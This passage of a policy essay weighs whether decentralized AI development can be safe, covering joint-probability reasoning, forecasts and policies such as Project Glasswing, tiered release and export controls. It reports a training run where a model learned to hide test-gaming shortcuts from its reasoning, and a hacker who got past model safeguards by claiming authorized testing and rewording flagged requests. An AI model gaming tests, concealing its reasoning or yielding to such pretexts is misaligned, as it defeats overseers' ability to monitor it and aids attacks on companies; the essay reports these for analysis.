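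Google's experience shows how an attempted fix can hide a problem. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test when it should be solving the task. According to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning in one training run. The run was small and not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's report:

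- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the actual solutions rose by 26%.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, the number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning.

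Some lessons from training do carry over to quite different situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero. Training them on documents about how Claude should act and why, or on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

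Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also tried training models directly on cases like those in the test, which improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. The training method seems to matter a great deal, and the most obvious one can produce a model that only looks aligned. It is still unclear whether the better methods will work on much more capable models.

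### Could less careful developers match the leaders?

Some of the leaders' work is easy to copy. A smaller developer can read *Teaching Claude Why* and write its own training documents, which might cost very little. Checking whether the training worked is harder. For its September assessment, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. At an assumed ten cents each, those reviews would cost about $920,000. Many companies could afford this, but they would also need people who know what to look for, and even Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident.

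Smaller developers also have no established standard to follow. Cotra notes that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AIs might try to undermine human control, and that companies may be training models to game the existing alignment tests. A developer could therefore score well on every published test and still have a dangerous model.

In practice, many developers weren't trying to match the leaders on safety when Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field in July 2025. Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, had published a framework for moderating inputs but no further capability testing. Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. Özcan and colleagues wrote that one company could publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considered too dangerous to release openly. The weak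 safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 suggest that this gap persisted in 2026.

After the White House accord on AI in September 2026, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", according to the list that Mowshowitz summarizes. Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled this better. Anthropic's remark may have been more about influence over the industry than technical ability. But if it is also true of alignment, the easy-alignment condition fails, because almost every developer in a decentralized world is in second place or further back.

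## How likely are all four conditions together, compared with each alone?

All four conditions together can't be more likely than the least likely one, and they may be much less likely. How much less likely depends on whether they tend to occur together. In one simple model, three of the conditions each have a 50% chance and the fourth has a 60% chance, and the chance of all four ranges from 5.6% to 12.25% depending on how they affect one another. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of the four together.

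### What the single probabilities settle

The chain rule gives the exact joint probability:

P(all four) = P(slow takeoff) × P(fast diffusion, given slow takeoff) × P(easy alignment, given both) × P(defense keeps pace, given all three)

Each factor is the probability of one condition, assuming the earlier ones hold. If the conditions are independent, the "given" clauses make no difference, and we can multiply the four individual probabilities.

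The probabilities of the four conditions limit their joint probability, even if we don't know how the conditions are linked. The joint probability can be no higher than the smallest of the four, which it reaches if the other three conditions hold whenever the least likely one does. It can be no lower than the sum of the four minus three, or zero if that is negative. For example, if each condition has an 80% chance of holding, each has a 20% chance of failing. If no two can fail together, the chance that one fails is 80%, so the chance that all four hold is 20%.

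| Chance of each condition | Lowest possible chance of all four | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 80% | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| 60% | 0% | 13% | 60% |
| 50% | 0% | 6% | 50% |

An optimist who gives each condition an 80% chance could therefore consistently believe either that all four will probably hold or that they probably won't. The range of possible joint probabilities is narrower when one condition is much less likely than the rest. If easy alignment has a 30% chance and the other three conditions have a 95% chance each, the joint probability must lie between 15% and 30%. In that case, it depends more on how hard alignment is than on how the conditions are linked.

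### A model with a shared cause

Suppose slow takeoff has a 50% chance and the other conditions depend on it like this:

| | If takeoff is slow | If takeoff is fast | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast diffusion | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Easy alignment | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Defense keeps pace | 70% | 30% | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but there are reasons for their directions. A slow takeoff gives incumbents time to strengthen their position, developers time to fix failures, and defenders time to build defenses.

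Multiplying the four overall probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. That is too low, because all four conditions can hold only if takeoff is slow, and a slow takeoff makes alignment and defense more likely to succeed. Each rises from 0.5 to 0.7, which more than makes up for the fall in the chance of fast diffusion from 0.6 to 0.5. The right figure is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 12.25%.

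Fast diffusion also does harm, because it encourages races and arms attackers sooner. Suppose that in slow-takeoff worlds with fast diffusion, alignment has a 60% chance of being easy and defense has a 50% chance of holding, while without fast diffusion the chances are 80% and 90%. Half of the slow-takeoff worlds have fast diffusion, so both averages are still 70%. But the strategy needs fast diffusion, so the joint probability falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 7.5%. This matches the figure for independent conditions only because two strong effects happen to cancel.

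If fast diffusion does more harm, leaving alignment at 50% and defense at 45% (against 90% and 95% without it), the result is 5.6%.

Easy alignment may also help defenders, since they could rely on their AI. Suppose that in the milder version, when takeoff is slow and diffusion is fast, defense keeps pace 60% of the time if alignment is easy and 35% if it is hard. Defense still keeps pace 50% of the time overall, but the joint probability rises to 9%.

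| Links between the conditions | Chance of all four |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| Takeoff speed affects the other three | 12.25% |
| The same, and fast diffusion harms alignment and defense | 7.5% |
| The same, with more harm from fast diffusion | 5.6% |
| The milder harm, and easy alignment helps defense | 9% |

Each condition's individual probability is the same in every row, so survey answers about each condition separately couldn't distinguish these cases.

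The third row also shows a problem for decentralization. Slow takeoff, easy alignment and adequate defense hold together in 25.5% of all worlds, which splits into 7.5% with fast diffusion and 18% with slow diffusion. Diffusion is therefore slow in about 70% of the worlds where the other three conditions hold. Most of the worlds that look safest in this model have a few leading projects that nobody else can easily match.

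### Estimating one condition given the others

The chain rule's result is only as accurate as the conditional probabilities used, which someone has to estimate. The best-known attempt to do this for AI risk is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which divides one path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

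| Premise | Chance |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build powerful AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% |
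| This destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised this estimate to over 10% in May 2022. Using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%.

Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth premise is the probability of a trillion dollars of damage assuming that misaligned systems are easier to build than aligned ones and tempting to use, not the overall probability as it looked from 2021. He thinks these assumptions make serious damage much more likely. For the decentralized strategy, we would similarly assume that takeoff will last more than three years and that rivals are a few months behind the leader before asking how likely it is that an ordinary developer can align a powerful model.

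People find it hard to judge the chance of each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones have been passed. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance and put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. Silver had probably judged the later stages with the Trump of 2015 in mind, instead of imagining a candidate strong enough to have passed the earlier ones.

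Yudkowsky adds that people overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid giving individual stages confident-sounding probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

Nate Soares of MIRI made the same complaint about Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Soares points out that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, their combined estimate tends toward 1 in 2^*n*, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own probabilities for a three-step version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

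The complaint also applies to the model of the four conditions. Four steps at 50% each multiply to 6.25%, and all the model's results are fairly close to that because its inputs are close to 50%. The differences between the rows show the effect of the links, but the overall level of the results mostly reflects the choice of inputs.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) defends the method against Yudkowsky, who had used Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) will work as a bad example. Kaufman's probabilities were already conditional, and he argues that going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, which is being too optimistic about plans. Businesses use the same method to predict how many people will complete every step of becoming a customer, and he says it works better than guessing the total.

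The opposite mistake is to not multiply at all. Van Gelder (2016), in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, discusses the claim that people do this when they judge a chain of independent events. Someone who thinks each of the four conditions is 80% likely might call the whole strategy likely, although the chance of all four holding would be 41% if they were independent.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims really do have many parts, and the skill is to divide them in the right places. If one factor affects several premises, it should be a premise itself. In the Trump example, that factor might have been whether he was a really effective campaigner. Takeoff speed is the equivalent factor in the model of the four conditions.

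Soares expects hidden common causes to make the later stages likelier once the earlier ones have happened, so multiplying their separate probabilities would give too low an answer. This may not hold for the four conditions, because some of them undermine each other. If fast diffusion does a lot of harm, multiplying the separate probabilities gives 7.5%, but the joint probability is 5.6%. Dismissing a low estimate as another multiple-stage fallacy therefore requires first checking whether the conditions make each other more or less likely.

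### Do the conditions really move together?

The governance analysts who set out Cooperative Development claimed several links among its conditions. For example, they claimed that longer timelines go with slower takeoff, because if transformative AI takes longer to develop, progress toward it is more gradual.

This is nearly true by definition if takeoff includes progress from today's AI onward, as in one of the analysts' definitions. It doesn't follow if takeoff starts at human-level AI, as in the three-year test. The link is still plausible, because whatever slows research before human level, such as good ideas getting harder to find, may keep slowing it afterward. But a long wait also gives the world time to accumulate chips, so a late breakthrough could run on far more hardware, making takeoff faster.

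The analysts also claim that offense tends to be stronger when alignment is harder. This seems right for cybersecurity and rogue AI, where defenders need AI they can rely on. The link matters less for defenses like masks and clean air, and it may be reversed for coups. It probably supports the strategy only moderately.

The analysts also link shorter timelines to stronger offense because society adopts defenses slowly, though that is mainly a reason to expect defenses to be late. If these claims are right, timelines are another shared cause that makes takeoff, alignment and defense more likely to go well or badly together, which raises the joint probability. But the claims are judgments, and the analysts didn't measure any of the links.

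In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith doubted that the difficulty of alignment depends much on how soon powerful AI arrives or how well society responds. That seems reasonable if difficulty is a basic fact about the technology. But the easy-alignment condition is broader, because it requires ordinary developers to succeed at modest cost. Time to publish good methods and train people to use them would help them do this, however hard the underlying problem is.

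One condition can also be evidence about another without affecting it. Carlsmith's example is that Yudkowsky might be "right about stuff in general". Yudkowsky expected takeoff to be fast and alignment to be hard. If takeoff turns out to be fast, people should trust his view of alignment somewhat more, even if speed has no effect on alignment. This is another reason to expect good news about takeoff and alignment to come together.

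### What forecasters have said

Takeoff has the most forecasts. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a chance of around 20% that AI research will speed itself up enough to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives over 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

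None of them was asked about the three-year test, but their answers set upper limits on the probability of passing it. AI in late 2026 can't yet do every job that a human expert can do from a computer, so if superintelligence arrives before 2029, it will come less than three years after human-level AI.

| Forecaster | Chance of an early superintelligence | Ceiling on slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | About 20% before 2029 | About 80% |
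| Christiano | About 33% within a year, without a slowdown | About 67% |
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% before 2029 | Under 50% |

These ceilings are approximate, since "more competent than any human expert" is a slightly weaker standard than "far better than the best humans". The true figures could also be much lower. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so most of the remaining 80% is worlds where human-level AI arrives after 2028. Some of those worlds could still have a six-month takeoff.

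A forecast that dates both milestones is more useful. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (“How far are we from RSI?”, where RSI means recursive self-improvement), 张 reports the views of three AI researchers, John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill. They think AI that can do any white-collar job could arrive in one to two years, and AI that surpasses the top human experts in three to five. The gap between the two could therefore be one to four years, a range that includes the three-year threshold.

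*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers how fast progress would be after human-level AI, which is the right starting point for measuring takeoff speed. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong. These answers favor a slow takeoff, but the survey predates the AI-driven speedup in research that METR found in 2026.

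Forecasts about alignment are harder to use. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Several together might do better, but the easy-alignment condition is stricter than his standard because smaller developers also have to succeed.

Forecasts of disaster don't show how likely any one condition is. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of a disastrous end at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Respondents to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave median answers of 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Someone could answer 5% because they think alignment is easy,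 or because they think it is hard but governments will probably stop in time.

There are measurements for fast diffusion and defense, such as the open-weight lag and the time companies take to install patches, but apparently no comparable probabilities. Combining Erdil's estimate for takeoff with Christiano's for alignment would also be unreliable, because each estimate depends on that person's view of everything else, and the chain rule applies only when all the probabilities come from one consistent view.

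Some researchers have tried to handle many linked factors at once. Convergence Analysis, a research group, describes a survey by Kilian and colleagues that covered 14 factors, including takeoff, diffusion and safety methods. The possible answers can be combined in more than 15 million ways, and the researchers reduced these to four scenarios by looking for clusters in experts' forecasts. Clarke and colleagues instead drew a diagram of how 26 factors affect one another and the risk of catastrophe. Neither project set out to estimate how likely the four conditions are to hold together.

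A joint forecast might not be very reliable. Convergence Analysis cites a tournament in which AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other about AI risk. They exchanged thousands of forecasts, but their views still didn't converge.

### When a surplus makes up for a shortage

Treating each condition as a yes-or-no question makes the strategy look more fragile than it is, because a surplus of one condition can make up for a shortage of another. A two-year takeoff fails the three-year test, but that may not matter if defenders need only six months.

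To see how much this could matter, suppose each condition has a score from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely and the four scores independent. A condition passes if it scores at least 0.5.

| What the strategy needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Every score is at least 0.5 | 6% |
| The average is at least 0.5, and no score is below 0.25 | 28% |
| The average is at least 0.5 | 50% |

The top row shows the case where the weakest condition alone determines the outcome, and the bottom row shows the case where the conditions fully substitute for each other. The truth is probably somewhere in between and differs for each pair of conditions. Months of warning and months of lag are interchangeable for most defenses, because the adaptation buffer is the sum of the two. Strong defenses could also contain a few misaligned AIs. But extra time doesn't help against a weapon that has no defense,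 and it may not help with an alignment failure that appears only in very capable models.

A condition can also hold too strongly. A lag of one week passes the test for fast diffusion easily, but it would leave defenders almost nothing except their warning time. If the lag can be at most 12 months, and defenders get six months of warning, the acceptable lags are:

| Time defenders need | Acceptable lag |
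|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 to 12 months |
| 18 months | Exactly 12 months |
| 24 months | None |

The measured open-weight lag of roughly four to seven months barely overlaps the first of these ranges. In the last row, fast diffusion and timely defense cannot both hold, and meeting the other two conditions helps only if doing so lengthens the warning or shortens the defensive work.

The joint probability also differs from the probability that the strategy succeeds. Suppose there is a 7.5% chance that all four conditions hold, and the strategy has a 90% chance of working if they do. Suppose it also has a 20% chance of working if at least one condition fails, because the shortfalls are small or people get lucky. Its total chance of success is then about 25%, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from cases where at least one condition fails.

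### The rivals need several things too

A low joint probability is a poor reason to reject decentralization until the alternatives have been assessed the same way. Soares warns that an estimate can depend on which outcome has to meet a list of requirements. Carlsmith made catastrophe depend on six premises, so survival needed only one of them to fail. In Soares's reversed example, humanity's survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, fairly easy alignment, and a competent research culture. If these have chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, survival has a chance of only 22.5%.

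The MIRI team lists four main requirements for a single national project, including staying ahead without a war and avoiding tyranny. A global halt needs the major powers to agree, inspectors to catch cheating, the agreement to last, and researchers to make good use of the time. Giving each requirement a 50% chance and multiplying yields about 6% for either list, the same as for decentralization's four conditions at those odds.

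Comparing such totals directly would be a mistake, though, because the number of items on a list is partly arbitrary. Splitting "agree" into "the United States agrees" and "China agrees" could halve the estimate for a halt without changing anything in the world. It is more informative to ask how each strategy does in the same kind of world:

- If alignment is very hard, decentralization and a single project both do badly, and a halt looks best.
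- If alignment is easy but one cheap weapon has no defense, decentralization does badly, while a single project might keep the weapon out of other hands.
- If alignment is easy and defenses are good, decentralization avoids the risk of tyranny that comes with a single project.

In comparing the three strategies, the analysts favor Cooperative Development when timelines are long and alignment is easier, a single project when timelines are fairly short, and a moratorium when alignment is very hard. They assumed that all three were feasible in principle and that the reader had no initial preference. Their results therefore show how the conditions should shift someone's opinion, but not which strategy has the best overall odds.

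A strategy with poor odds can still be a good starting point if people can abandon it in time. The analysts think Cooperative Development is the most flexible of the three, because governments could later tighten the rules into a moratorium or back a single project. A single project would be harder to reverse once it had set off an arms race.

The strategy has that flexibility only if careful developers keep a lead. Once a dangerous model's weights are public, a halt can stop later models but can't recall that one, and a single project can no longer keep the model's capabilities to itself. Anyone who thinks the four conditions are unlikely to hold together therefore has a reason to learn more about alignment and defense before letting the most capable models spread.

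## Can policy make the conditions compatible?

Policy can ease the conflicts among the conditions, mainly by slowing the spread of a few dangerous capabilities while defenders catch up. It probably can't remove the conflicts, because nearly every tool that slows the spread gives somebody the power to decide who gets those capabilities.

| Proposal | Helps | Harms | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
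| Early access for defenders | Defense | Fast diffusion, for a while | The developer that picks the defenders |
| Public funding for defenses | Defense | Nothing directly | Whoever chooses the projects |
| Release tiered by danger | Defense | Fast diffusion of the most capable models | Whoever sets and runs the tests |
| Liability | Defense and careful development | Fast diffusion, if developers stop publishing weights | Courts |
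| Temporary cut in computing power | Slow takeoff | Defenders who rely on AI | The bodies that can switch chips off |
| Competition policy and shared computing power | Fast diffusion | Alignment, if more developers race | Regulators and whoever allocates the computing time |

### Early access for defenders

Early access programs give chosen defenders a strong model before attackers can get a comparable one. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) call the broader aim "differential access", which means widening the gap between what defenders and attackers can do as much as possible.

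Project Glasswing put this into practice. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the program began in April with eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits to use Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Fixing flaws turned out to be harder than finding them. By late May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Companies fixing their own code moved much faster, using a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

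The open-source backlog then grew. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck analyzed Anthropic's published figures, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by AI, including unconfirmed ones | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Confirmed as real, without duplicates | 5,276 |
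| Publicly fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had publicly fixed about 4% of the confirmed flaws. Between Garrity's September and November analyses, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger but marked only 15 flaws as fixed. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take decades. Checking the reports also takes maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities.

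These figures understate what Glasswing achieved, because they leave out partners' own software and fixes that nobody announced. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws found through the program between April and July. But that count comes partly from a survey of partners, and outsiders have little way to check it. Schneier had already responded to the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

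Early access also misses defenders whom nobody thought to invite. Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, a think tank, says Hugging Face had to rely on GLM-5.2 to analyze more than 17,000 log entries after OpenAI's agents broke in. Filters on leading commercial models blocked the entries because they were full of attack code, and Hugging Face wasn't one of the roughly 150 organizations in Glasswing, which could use a model without those filters.

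Yadav concludes that most countries should build their cyber defenses on open models. The case is good evidence that a fixed list will leave out some victims. It is weaker evidence for open weights, which attackers can also use, because verifying defenders faster might have solved the problem too. Anthropic moved in that direction in October by letting any security team or individual researcher apply for access. It aims to answer applications for the lowest tier within two days, which is still a long time for a company under attack.

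### Paying for defenses ahead of need

Ee and Kraprayoon argue that a head start is worth little unless someone uses it to install defenses. They want a cybersecurity version of Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up Covid vaccines. The government would first identify the organizations that need help most urgently, such as water and power companies and the makers of software that many industries use. It would then pay to turn AI models into tools those organizations can use, and send engineers to install them.

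A US health research agency, ARPA-H, is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, and on simulated hospitals to test them. Governments could also promise to buy any tool that meets a set standard, which would give security companies a reason to serve customers they now neglect.

This proposal conflicts least with the other conditions because it shortens the time defenders need without withholding anything from anyone. In the earlier example of an 18-month defense that arrives eight months late, cutting the work to ten months would help as much as delaying diffusion by eight months.

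So far, most of the money has gone to finding flaws. At launch, Anthropic's credits were worth up to 25 times its donations. In August it added a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

Someone has to choose which projects get the money. Buterin worries that expert panels favor their friends, while public votes favor well-known projects over obscure software that other projects depend on. He proposes "deep funding", in which jurors make small comparisons, such as which of two programs contributed more to a third. Competing AI models extend those judgments to thousands of other programs, and the models that best match the jurors get the most weight. This decentralizes the choice of projects, although a donor or government must still supply the money.

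Societies have often adapted after a technology spread. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of road deaths, which measures such as seatbelts, airbags and drunk-driving laws began to reduce around 1970 even as the number of cars kept rising. But the decline came after decades of deaths. Learning from accidents works when each accident is small, so investing in defenses in advance matters most for threats like pandemics, where the first failure could be enormous.

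### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish a model's weights only when they can show it is safe to do so. Most models could stay open. For more dangerous ones, only vetted researchers could download the weights, much as UK Biobank shares health data. Others could run experiments in a sandbox, a controlled environment that prevents them from copying the model. Government AI safety institutes would set the danger thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as biology.

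The specialists may not agree. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from RAND. Both found that AI couldn't yet create a biological threat without a lot of human expertise. But the National Academies studied specialized design tools and were fairly reassuring, while RAND studied general-purpose models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. Regulators could set very different thresholds depending on which report they relied on.

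Simple proxies for danger, such as training cost, go out of date quickly. A 2024 California bill, SB-1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin points out that DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million. Testing what a model can do is harder, but it would identify a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Testers would have to remove the model's safeguards first, since users of an open-weight model can remove them too.

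Tiered release gives defenders more time only if every developer near the frontier takes part. Its restrictions on access also have no guaranteed end. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

### Can dangerous uses spread slowly while others spread fast?

The conditions don't all have to hold for every capability at the same time. Defenders must be ready before a dangerous capability spreads, but translation and tutoring can spread before the ultraviolet lamps are installed. If policy could delay only the dangerous capabilities, it might keep most of the benefits of fast diffusion without most of the harm. With the invented probabilities used earlier, removing the harm that fast diffusion does to alignment and defense raises the chance that all four conditions hold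 from 7.5% to 12.25%.

The same capability often serves both attackers and defenders. In cybersecurity, both need to find flaws and test whether those flaws are exploitable. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls building sufficiently strong and precise safeguards a major challenge.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* tries to separate the uses by tier. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access adds building attacks and breaking into systems with the owner's permission. The Hacker News reports how the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 handled 50 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark:

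| Access | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 |
| Red Team Access | 0 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. Filters can therefore block most attack work for ordinary defenders, although these results don't show how often they also block legitimate work. Professional testers need the dangerous capability, so the only protection in their case is checking who they are.

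A user's own word is not enough to establish that security testing is authorized. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a fairly unskilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he was doing authorized security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine violations and GPT-5.2 flagged one, and each time he reworded the request and carried on.

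Uren concludes that trying to keep such capabilities from criminals is futile and that governments should work on securing computers instead. Checks on business records and past work might well have stopped this hacker. But Uren adds that the hacker could now do the same with a model running on his own machine, without any checks. In cybersecurity, then, separating users works only for frontier models, and only until open-weight models catch up.

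Harmful and defensive uses look easier to separate in biology. Few people have a legitimate need for help making a virus more dangerous, and defenses such as air filters can be installed without it. Vaccine researchers are a harder case, because they may need to know what makes a virus dangerous. Developers might also erase dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing its weights, a technique called machine unlearning. Özcan and colleagues warn that it is unclear whether the erasure would survive determined retraining.

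Even where separation works, it limits decentralization, because access through a monitored account doesn't count as fast diffusion. Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability is compatible with the strategy if the delay ends once defenses are in place, but if there is no defense against a weapon, the delay would have to be permanent.

### What the United States and China did in 2026

Both governments have begun to control how frontier AI spreads, though neither limits itself to the most dangerous capabilities.

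In June, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

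Thirty days gives defenders little time to fix anything, especially if only the government has access. The public also can't tell what would lead the administration to block a model. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense or critical infrastructure. These categories protect state secrets, and a model in one of them may not be especially dangerous to the rest of the world. The commerce ministry also cited the risk of misuse, including AI that can write malicious software on its own, as a reason for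 the controls, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

The draft treats services and weights differently. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, but companies would need approval to deploy models containing restricted technology overseas. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state television said days later that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad.

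For now, the exemption keeps open-weight models available. But it covers what developers have already published. A new model might need a license, and Beijing could make licenses slower or harder to get. Because the short open-weight lag depends on a few Chinese companies, Beijing would have considerable control over diffusion everywhere. Slower licensing would give defenders worldwide more time, but they would have no say in how much.

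### Liability and an emergency brake

Buterin prefers liability because it doesn't require a regulator to predict which models will be dangerous. People harmed by an AI could sue its user, who decides what it does. They could also sue the companies that built or hosted it, since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe.

Buterin also suggests making people liable for their equipment if an AI hacks it and uses it to do catastrophic harm. Operators of data centers and laboratories would have a strong reason to secure them, whoever built the AI. This helps defense without anyone deciding what may spread. But it could ruin a small utility that was itself a victim, and it works poorly for the largest disasters. If a company with $1 billion causes $100 billion of damage, it can pay for only 1% of it, so it has far too little reason to be careful. Buterin adds that liability wouldn't restrain militaries.

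If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. New industrial AI chips would contain a component that shuts them down unless three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all sign an approval every week. A signature could not authorize some chips without authorizing all of them, so no government could exempt its own.

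A pause like this would slow the takeoff and give everyone time to prepare, but it would also take AI away from defenders. Consumer devices would be exempt, so a criminal running a small model at home would lose nothing, while a hospital that relies on a cloud service to detect intruders might lose its protection. The bodies could reduce this problem by making smaller cuts, but the scheme couldn't exempt only the hospital's provider.

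### Keeping a slow takeoff from favoring the leaders

Competition policy could stop leading companies from turning a few years' head start into permanent control. Regulators could make leaders sell access to their models, as Forethought suggests, and bar them from cutting off customers they compete with. They could also let companies agree on safety measures but not on prices, which would address part of the dispute over pacing. Court cases take years, so rules that apply from the start would probably do more than lawsuits.

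Governments could also build data centers and share the computing time. The European Union plans several AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. But Anthropic's 2025 deal with Google alone covered up to a million chips, so a public center probably couldn't support a developer at the frontier for long.

Public computing time could help smaller projects a great deal. Researchers could use it to develop and publish alignment methods that ordinary developers can copy, test open-weight models, and build tools for hospitals. This would help alignment and defense without bringing more companies into the race. Using the same chips to help challengers catch up would speed diffusion but add to race pressure. Whoever allocates the computing time would have to choose between these uses, and could refuse developers it disliked.

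### Does the remedy create a central authority?

The main objection to most of these policies is that whoever decides what may spread is already a central authority. If the world is safe only because that authority holds back the dangerous capabilities, the strategy is no longer decentralized.

The gatekeeper also usually keeps the capability it denies to others. Anthropic has its strongest hacking models and decides who else may use them, and it can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees policy violations. The US government helps review applicants for the top tier and runs its own hacking operations. Buterin makes the related argument that danger often comes from the center, citing the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

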